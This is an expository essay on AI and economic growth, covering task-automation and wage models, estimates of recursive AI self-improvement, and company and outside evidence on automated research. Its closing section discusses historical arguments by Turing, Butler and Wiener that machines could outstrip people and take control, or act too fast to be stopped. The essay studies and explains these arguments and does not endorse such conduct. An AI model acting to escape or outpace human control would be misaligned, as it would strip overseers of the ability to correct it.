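Russell valued a roughly tenfold rise in world output at $13.5 quadrillion by dividing the extra yearly output by a discount rate of 5%. This calculation is correct only if the gain starts at once, stays the same size and lasts forever. The result also depends heavily on the rate, since the same gain would be worth $33.7 quadrillion at 2% and $6.7 quadrillion at 10%.

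Russell also gives a value of $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in. He doesn't subtract the cost of building the machines, or allow for the pollution that ten times as much production might cause and the minerals it might require. But he also doesn't assume any new inventions. The gain comes from using existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale, because general-purpose machines could plan and build a bridge or a factory without many specialists and subcontractors.

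The most demanding part of Russell's tenfold increase in total output is its speed. According to Russell, the last tenfold rise in world output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010. To increase total output tenfold within twenty years, the world economy would have to grow by about 12% a year, and to do it within ten years, by about 26%. At 2% a year, it would take more than a century.

### Why doing every task differs from doing most tasks

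Whether machines could deliver this depends partly on bottleneck tasks, which machines cannot yet do and which limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. Pins show how little one cheap product can matter. In Adam Smith's day a workshop made almost 5,000 pins a day for each worker, and Langlois reports that by 1980 the figure was about 6 million. This more than thousandfold increase didn't make people a thousand times richer, because they also need houses, food and haircuts.

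The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, it can't. Above 1, enough of one task can make up for having almost none of another. Economists often use 0.5 for tasks, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

Suppose output depends on a very large number of equally important tasks, and people start by doing one unit of each. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts done, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/amount. Output therefore starts at 1.

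Now suppose machines do a share s of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. For those tasks, 1/amount falls to zero. The workers who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, a share 1 − s of the total, so the amount of each remaining task rises to 1/(1 − s). The average of 1/amount across all tasks is then (1 − s)², and output is its reciprocal, 1/(1 − s)².

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers don't move | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
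|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 68% | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

As long as people must still do some fixed share of tasks, output has a ceiling, even though the machines' work is free and unlimited. That ceiling rises without limit as s, the share of tasks machines can do, approaches 1. The last few per cent of tasks raise output more than all the earlier ones. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by another hundred.

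In this model, Russell's tenfold increase in output requires about 68% of tasks to become free, which is well short of human level. That share depends heavily on how easily tasks can substitute for each other. If they couldn't substitute at all, 90% of tasks would have to become free, even if workers moved to the remaining ones.

The model also shows how wages could be enormous when machines do nearly every task but very low when they do them all. Because the machines cost nothing, all the income goes to the workers, who would be 10,000 times better off with 99% of tasks automated. At 100%, no task needs a person, so a worker's labour is worth only as much as that of a machine in the same job.

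### Wages when machines are not free

Real machines cost money, and an economy has only so many of them at any time. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, added this limit to the task model, and their results are much less extreme at first. If an economy starts with equal amounts of capital and labour, automating every task only doubles output, because the machines then do as much work as the people. With ten times as much capital as labour, output grows elevenfold.

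In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads. At first, automation lets workers concentrate on the tasks that still need them, which makes the whole economy more productive. Later, too many workers compete for too few tasks. Labour stops being scarce once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. That share is half if the two amounts are equal, and 10/11, or about 91%, if there is ten times as much capital as labour.

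Wages can fall very suddenly. In the example with ten times as much capital, Korinek and Suh set the elasticity at 0.2, which makes tasks even harder to substitute for one another. By their formula, wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level when machines can do about 83% of tasks. By 91%, wages have dropped about 85%, back to where they started. Pay would rise for most of the process, so a worker might reasonably conclude that automation was good for wages.

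Korinek and Suh then simulated four scenarios in which people can save and build more machines. For the two AGI scenarios, they used a 2023 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What happens to the remaining human tasks | Output and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise too |
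| Baseline AGI | None are left after 20 years | Long-run growth reaches 18% a year; wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | None are left after 5 years | Fast growth starts sooner; wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh's parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.4 units of output. It falls by roughly 64%, to 0.5, and stays there while the rest of the economy grows by 18% a year. This is gloomier than Restrepo's result that average wages end up higher than before AGI. The difference is probably partly because Korinek and Suh begin with an economy that already has 4.6 times as much capital as labour, where human work is scarce and well paid, so workers have more to lose.

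In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages can collapse even though human tasks never run out. The outcome depends on whether people build machines fast enough to keep up with automation, because more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages grow fastest in the long run if 9% of the remaining human tasks disappear each year. If more than 18% disappear each year, wages eventually fall to the cost of having machines do the same work. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a plainer summary of these scenarios, describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

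The 18% growth rate follows almost directly from the numbers Korinek and Suh chose. Once automation is complete, each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, however much capital there already is. Subtracting 0.1 for wear and 0.04 for people's impatience leaves 0.36, and their assumption about how strongly people prefer steady consumption halves this to 0.18. If each unit of capital produced only 0.3, growth would be 8%. The simulation shows that growth could be far faster than today's 2%, but 18% isn't a firm forecast.

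The more doubtful assumption is that capital never becomes less productive as it accumulates. Korinek and Suh tested this by adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income. Growth then eventually stops, and wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Labour stops being scarce after 25 years, although there are always tasks that machines can't do. They also considered automated research, which could offset these effects by making every input more productive.

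Governments could influence the outcome too. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic jobs" to mean work that society reserves for people even when machines can do it, such as the work of priests and judges. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep growing. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output.

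### Why economists' growth estimates differ so much

Other economists' estimates look incompatible with an economy growing by 18% a year. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years.

He started with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and another that using it would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early language models suggested average savings of about 27% of labour costs, or about 14% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives roughly 0.66%. He then lowered the figure to 0.53% because the experiments had covered tasks that are easier to learn than many of those AI would take on later.

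Acemoglu's findings and those of Korinek and Suh can both be right, because they answer different questions. Acemoglu estimated the effect of 2024's AI over the next decade, using a method that works for small changes and isn't meant for machines that can do everything. His result depends heavily on how much of the cost AI saves. In the simple task model above, making his 4.6% of tasks completely free would raise output by about 10%, or fifteen times his estimate. His figures for the savings also came from models of 2023 or earlier, and newer systems can complete much longer tasks. If the share of tasks and the savings were each three times as high, his estimate would be nine times as high, or about 6% over the decade. That would be a large effect by ordinary standards but far below Russell's tenfold increase.

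*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), by Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, examines whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year this century, doubling about every two and a half years. Today, higher output doesn't lead to more workers, since richer families tend to have fewer children. If AI systems could replace workers, the economy could use its extra output to build more of them, and they would produce still more output. This feedback requires AI that can replace people in almost all work, because otherwise the remaining human tasks would limit growth. Davidson concluded that such growth was plausible, though far from certain.

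In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such an acceleration had begun. He argued that the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. If it can do so easily, cheaper computing should raise capital's share of income and make productivity growth keep speeding up. In American data, capital's share had risen somewhat, but productivity growth had slowed. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that an acceleration was not near.

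Nordhaus's data all come from before ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about the systems of 2026. Even with newer data, an economy could fail his tests for decades and still be on its way to an acceleration, because in the task model output changes slowly while many human tasks remain and very quickly when few are left.

| Source | What it covers | Most important assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
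| Acemoglu | Ten years from 2024 | AI cuts costs modestly in 4.6% of tasks | Productivity rises by at most 0.66% in total |
| Nordhaus | Past American data | Easy replacement of other inputs would already be visible | No acceleration soon |
| Davidson | Growth up to 2100 | AI can replace workers, and output pays for more AI | Growth above 30% a year is plausible |
| Korinek and Suh | The transition to AGI | Capital stays equally productive as it accumulates | 18% a year and a wage collapse if machines can do every task |
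| Restrepo | The long run after AGI | Compute grows without limit | Output grows as fast as compute, and labour's share falls to zero |

The estimates differ mainly on how many tasks machines can do and how cheaply they can do them. They differ less on what would happen to output if machines could do every task, although the speed of the change would depend on how quickly people could build the machines and whether land or minerals would run short. Many economists would add that law, custom and slow-moving organisations could delay all of this by decades.

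### What firms and payrolls show so far

The evidence up to 2026 concerns machines that can do some tasks in some jobs, so it can test what these models predict for the early stages of automation but not for the end. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American firms whether they use AI. When it first asked in 2023, using a narrower question, fewer than 4% said yes. On the current question, the share rose from 18% to 22% within eight months. Adoption is rising quickly, but more than three quarters of firms still answer no. The survey figure also counts a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that has automated a whole department.

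Software is probably the best place to look for an effect on output, because programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared several stages of software development. According to a summary by MIT's business school, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and there was no corresponding rise in downloads.

Bottleneck tasks in programming would produce this pattern. Before a firm releases a program, somebody has to decide what it should do, test it and fix what breaks. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, making about 36% of the work 2.8 times as productive raises output by 30% if nobody moves to other tasks. This calculation is only illustrative, since the 180% gain it uses is the top of a range. The downloads suggest another limit, the time people have to try new software. Neither limit has to be permanent, as AI systems are also getting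 better at testing.

Effects on employment are easiest to see among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It compared people of the same age in jobs more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. In the August 2026 update the gap was 19%, although there was no widespread displacement of workers in general.

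Interest rates also rose after 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm, and they still found the gap when they left out technology companies. A general slump in technology is therefore a less likely explanation, but the study is observational, and firms may have cut junior jobs because of what they expected AI to do later.

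*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on the earnings or hours of Danish workers who used them. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. The records ended in 2024, before firms had access to systems that can work for hours without help, and an average over workers of all ages could hide losses among the youngest.

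The American data also fit Simon's argument quite well. Employment of older workers in the same exposed jobs held steady or grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge from books and courses, which is most of what new graduates offer, than knowledge gained on the job. If so, experienced workers would still have a comparative advantage. So far, firms have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, with little change in pay. But firms that stop hiring beginners will eventually have fewer experienced workers to promote.

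## Machines that carry out research on machines

If machines can do every kind of intellectual work, they can also design machines. Korinek and Suh mentioned automated research mainly as a way to offset shortages of fixed resources such as minerals. I. J. Good expected much more from it. He thought that once machines could design better machines, progress would no longer depend on the number or ability of human researchers. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

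Part of the idea is older than Good's papers. *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion* quotes the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who wrote that a complex enough machine could assemble copies of itself and, because it could learn, could also "make other machines better adapted to its environment". McCulloch did not claim that each generation would arrive faster than the last.

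### Good's argument and its missing step

Good argued three times that machines could be used to design better machines. He first did so in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He said that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could put it to work designing an even better one, and an explosion would "clearly occur".

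*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes how people might build a machine that can design a better one. The hardest part would be reaching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

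The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
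5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Step 1 is a definition and step 2 is hard to dispute. Step 3 has a small gap, because the definition compares the machine with one person, while developing a new computer takes thousands of engineers. A machine that beats the best engineer might still do worse than the whole industry. But its owners could probably close this gap easily by running many copies of it.

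Step 5 does not follow from the first four steps alone. They establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how long the work takes. Suppose the first machine's ability is 100, its successor's is 110, the next machine's is 115, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its predecessor, but none is more than 20% better than the first. In a note to the 1962 paper, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed. His conclusion therefore requires another premise, that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep progress from slowing down.

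Good came close to stating this premise when he replied to the British computing pioneer B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one. Nobody could have had measurements to support this in 1965.

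Good had also considered how the premise might fail. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a company or a country can be too large. This could explain why evolution has not made people cleverer. He preferred other explanations, such as that a much bigger head would make people top-heavy, a problem that need not limit a machine. An editor of the 1962 book objected that some scientific problems may be so hard that even excellent machines would take a very long time to make progress.

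Good was right about some of the engineering. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, and today's leading systems are large neural networks that developers train partly in this way. He was less accurate about the transition. In 1959 he thought no artificial brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. But hundreds of millions of people already use machines that fall well short of his definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

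### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) tried to work out how fast the process would go. He divided the development of the field into seven milestones, of which only the first had already happened.

| Milestone | What it consists of | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting that launched the field | 1956 |
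| B | A general theory of problem solving, including learning and the invention of new concepts | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine near human level at solving problems in fields such as mathematics, science and industry | A few years after C and D |
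| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

Solomonoff's order has not held up perfectly. Language models can now read almost any English text, but researchers got there without the general theory he regarded as the main bottleneck. He was right, though, that a machine would have to learn English, because nobody could program in all the ways context changes a word's meaning.

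Milestones F and G deal with the gap in Good's third step by comparing machines with the whole research community. Solomonoff estimated that no more than several thousand creative scientists and engineers were behind advances in computing, so ten thousand copies of a Milestone E machine would roughly match them.

He used two equations to describe what would happen next. In them, c is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.

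- dc/dt = R × x. The community grows faster when people spend more or when computing is cheaper.
- d(ln x)/dt = k × c. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community.

In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years, so Solomonoff set k at (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. If the community doubles in size, the cost halves every two years instead.

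Dividing the second equation by the first gives the amount by which x rises for each small rise in c. Adding these up gives x = 1 + k(c² − 1)/(2R), and putting that back into the first equation leaves only c:

dc/dt = R + k(c² − 1)/2

Because of the c², a large community that doubles in size grows about four times as fast, so for any R above zero, c becomes infinite after a finite time. According to Solomonoff, this takes 4.6 years if R = 1, 11.1 years if R = 0.1 and 21.5 years if R = 0.01. The exact solutions are about 0.1 years shorter. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

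When the equation is solved for R = 0.1, most of the growth comes late. The community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size and 10.9 years to reach a hundred times. It becomes infinite at 11.0 years. Someone who checked after five years would find that the community had not quite doubled, and might expect it to double again in the next five.

Solomonoff used rough prices to estimate a date for this. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If the cost fell a thousandfold in forty years, the ten thousand machines would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then would give R = 0.1 and put the "infinity point" at about 2036.

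A large AI company now spends $10 million on computing in less than a week, so his budget was far too small. But his equations apply only once machines can do the work of a computer scientist. By 2025 money was no longer the main obstacle on his path, but no machine yet fully met Milestone E.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He questioned whether the cost of computing would keep falling steadily, since the fall had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For undiscovered technologies, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He expected instead that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years, which he thought could fit a century's worth of inventions into a single year.

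After finishing the paper, he thought he might have underestimated the cost of a brain's worth of hardware by a factor of 3 to 10. He also thought this was partly offset because he had probably overestimated how much hardware a machine would need to match all computer scientists. People can share ideas only slowly, through speech and writing, whereas the parts of one large machine would have full access to each other.

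### The condition for research to speed itself up

In his equations, Solomonoff also assumes that a researcher stays just as productive after computing becomes a thousand times cheaper. Economists who study research usually find that researchers become less productive as a field advances. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers, because new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easier ones.

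*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard economic model of research to AI. In a simple version, the percentage growth rate of AI systems' ability, A, is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β), where L is the amount of research effort.

λ measures the return to added effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes growth about 52% faster (2^0.6 = 1.52), less than twice as fast because researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then after ability doubles, the same effort produces a growth rate about 29% lower.

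Suppose AI systems do the research, so that effort rises in proportion to their ability. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if, and only if, λ/β exceeds 1. Good's argument was missing this premise. Solomonoff had in effect set λ to 1 and β to 0, which is why ability in his equations reaches infinity in a finite time whatever the budget.

Suppose ability first doubles in 12 months. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of 12/(1 − 0.933) months, or about 15 years. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit.

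| Ability compared with the start | Time taken if λ = 0.6 | Next doubling | Time taken if λ = 0.4 | Next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 years | 10 months | 3.2 years | 15 months |
| About 1,000 times | 7.5 years | 6 months | 13.9 years | 2 years |
| About 1 million times | 11.2 years | 3 months | 41.8 years | 4 years |
| About 1 billion times | 13.1 years | 6 weeks | 97.5 years | 8 years |

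The two cases are hard to tell apart at first because they reach eight times the starting ability only about five months apart, and measurements of AI ability are probably too rough for anyone to notice the difference early enough. The slower case falls short of an explosion, but it would also change the world a great deal, since ability still rises a thousandfold in 14 years.

Cunningham and colleagues criticise Good for treating the intelligence explosion as certain. They also distinguish between automatable and self-accelerating AI research, which people often confuse. AI research is automatable when AI systems can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. It is self-accelerating when progress keeps getting faster without additional people or chips from outside. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow if ideas became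 harder to find faster than the machines improved.

### Chips, experiments and people

In the simple condition, research effort depends only on intelligence, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate suggesting that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. If AI systems did the work of a million extra researchers but the company had no more chips, many of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

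How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. A good researcher may learn as much from a small experiment as a mediocre researcher does from a large one, but some questions about large models may need a large model to answer them. Researchers have tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments by looking at how AI companies divided their spending between staff and chips when prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive.

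Training a model also takes computing power, and some of the best algorithms may only work well at a large scale. Algorithms for pretraining, the main stage of training, have improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models but about 2.5 times a year for the largest ones, according to research by Gundlach and colleagues. If that pattern is inherent to the technology, a sudden wave of better algorithms won't help much until companies have built enough data centres to use them. However, companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models, and with fewer chips they might have looked for different ones.

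Access to chips also depends partly on politics. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Tasks that AI systems can't yet do are the other main obstacle. Suppose writing code takes up 60% of a project, and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it goes only about 2.2 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times faster. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and bottleneck tasks limit output in the wider economy in the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because its AI, Claude, now writes code faster than people can review it.

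The same thing can happen between different parts of an AI system. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing needed for that stage, training becomes only twice as efficient. Other improvements are also limited. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while, then slows until AI can help with the part that holds it back.

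One serious reply to this is that companies can buy their way past some bottlenecks. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the AI better still. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with others in which progress in one field of research helps another. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. That infinity calls for the same caution as Solomonoff's. The more useful result is that loops too weak to cause explosive growth separately can cause it together.

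The other reply is that AI systems may learn to do the remaining tasks before those tasks slow progress much. Davidson and colleagues find that, in their model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The critics doubt that it will. Reviewing code is probably easier to automate than deciding which research is worth doing, because someone can test whether a program works within minutes, while it may take years to find out that a research direction was a bad one.

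Even if AI research accelerated, progress in other fields might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with economically valuable work in general. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. They could therefore get much better at AI research and solve old mathematical problems while remaining poor at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. But a system excellent at AI research might also discover how to make AI learn from much less data, which would help AI with almost everything.

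80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that even without an explosion in AI research, other feedback loops could greatly speed up change in society, over five to twenty years instead of a few months. One of these loops is probably the economic one in Davidson's earlier work on growth.

### What the companies measured themselves

Most of the evidence about AI research in 2026 comes from the companies that build the systems. They have the best data, but they also sell the product, and outsiders can check very little of what they report.

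Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Neither figure measures how much faster research goes. Some code is longer than it needs to be, and Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity rose far more than software releases did.

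Anthropic compared its researchers' choices in AI research with Claude's. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and by April 2026 the newer Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic was testing its own model, but if the test was fair, Claude may be learning some of the judgement that many people expected to remain a bottleneck.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth suggests researchers find the systems useful, but it doesn't show how much the systems help them.

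### What outsiders found

Public tests show clear progress on some parts of research. CORE-Bench gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Company reports also show models beating people given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, though the models often fail at complicated debugging.

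Original research is harder, and the evidence on it is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies. In the first, by Si and colleagues (2025), which involved more than 100 researchers in language processing, AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's ideas. In the second, Trehan and Chopra (2026) described four attempts to have AI systems do research on their own and found weaknesses both in judging what was worth doing and in carrying it out. Four attempts are a very small sample, but both findings can be right, since an idea may be rated highly and still fail when somebody tries it.

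Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI research already accelerates by itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. In their fuller version of the condition, three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

- The return to research. Algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also grew about threefold, so they set this at 1.
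- The effect of better algorithms on ability. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 index points.
- The effect of ability on research. This is the share by which one more index point raises research effort, and nobody has measured it well.

The third quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

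Cunningham and colleagues compared this condition with a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), well short of the 15% required, which would have meant a roughly tenfold gain.

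The 9% is probably too high. People are not very good at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, not 4. Also, staff account for only part of the cost of research. If their share is about a third, as an estimate in the paper suggests, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 1.6 times, which would reduce the 9% to 3% a point.

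But the 15% could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the requirement to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The result therefore depends on the choice of estimates, and the companies have not published the data that would settle it, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

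In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, described the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They did not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each index point to grow, because better models can take over parts of research that earlier ones could not help with.

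Anthropic does not claim that the explosion has begun. According to The Decoder, the company describes three possible futures: progress stalls, people keep control of the direction while AI makes them far more productive, or AI takes over its own development completely. Anthropic sees itself on the second path, where a firm of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. It considers a stall unlikely because it has seen no sign of one.

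If research had already sped up a great deal, AI models should be improving faster too. Epoch AI's figures do not show this yet. Its index for the best models rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025, and a later estimate that runs to September 2026 gives about 14. But the steady pace is not good evidence that AI contributes nothing to research, because progress might have slowed without its help as ideas got harder to find. In the example with λ = 0.6, the growth rate after three years is only about 25% higher than at the start, which would be easy to miss in an index that rises by a few points with each new model.

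## Whether people would stay in control

Machines that improve themselves might become too capable for people to direct. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave in Manchester in 1951, Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". He added that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. Readers still disagree about whether he meant it.

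### Turing's talk and its readers

Russell treats the passage as a serious forecast. He argues that people have power over other species because they are more intelligent, so anyone who builds machines more intelligent than people must find a way to keep power over them forever.

Articles on Oxford University Press's blog, OUPblog, and in IEEE Spectrum take the opposite view, that Turing was making fun of the alarm of his day. Newspapers in the late 1940s and early 1950s warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and described a test version of Turing's own computer as nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. The OUPblog article argues that Turing signalled his irony by saying the machines would take control in the way described in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. Russell's quotation of Turing ends just before that reference.

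Turing spent most of the talk on how a schoolmaster might educate a machine, using one key for pleasure and another for pain. Near the end, he asked his listeners to assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines were possible. He joked that intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but that this fear was probably mistaken because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up. He then argued that the machines would pull ahead because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

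Turing joked about intellectuals, but he presented machine control as a conclusion and gave reasons for it. His reference to Butler's *Erewhon* doesn't settle whether he was serious, because Butler had made the same argument in an 1863 article. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes the article at length. In it, Butler expected machines eventually to hold "the real supremacy over the world" and proposed destroying every one of them.

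OUPblog takes its funniest evidence from a different talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which Turing gave on BBC radio the same year. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species, and that the pig or the rat might supersede us too. But people have lived with pigs and rats for a long time without the animals getting much cleverer, he said, while the danger from machines was much closer. The blog quotes only the word "remote" from his description of that danger as "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

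Turing could also have been ironic and serious at once. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that he deliberately used irony to argue for ideas that shocked his contemporaries. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) reads his vision partly as a warning about humanity's excessive dominance over nature, which would explain why he sounded so calm about humans losing that dominance.

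Turing's text best supports the forecast that, if people build such machines, they should expect to lose control of them at some point. Turing gave no date and did not say how bad this would be. The passage does not mention objectives, though Russell believes that Turing was thinking of machines with badly chosen ones. In *Erewhon*, the feared machines gain power mainly because people come to depend on them.

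### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener did describe a mechanism. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which appeared in the journal *Science* in 1960, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Machines can go beyond the limits of the people who design them. A program for playing draughts (checkers) had already learned to beat its author.
2. Machines also act much faster than people. Someone may understand perfectly well how a machine works and still understand what it is doing too late, like a driver who sees a wall only when the car is about to hit it.
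3. People therefore cannot count on stopping a machine once it has started.
4. So they must be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

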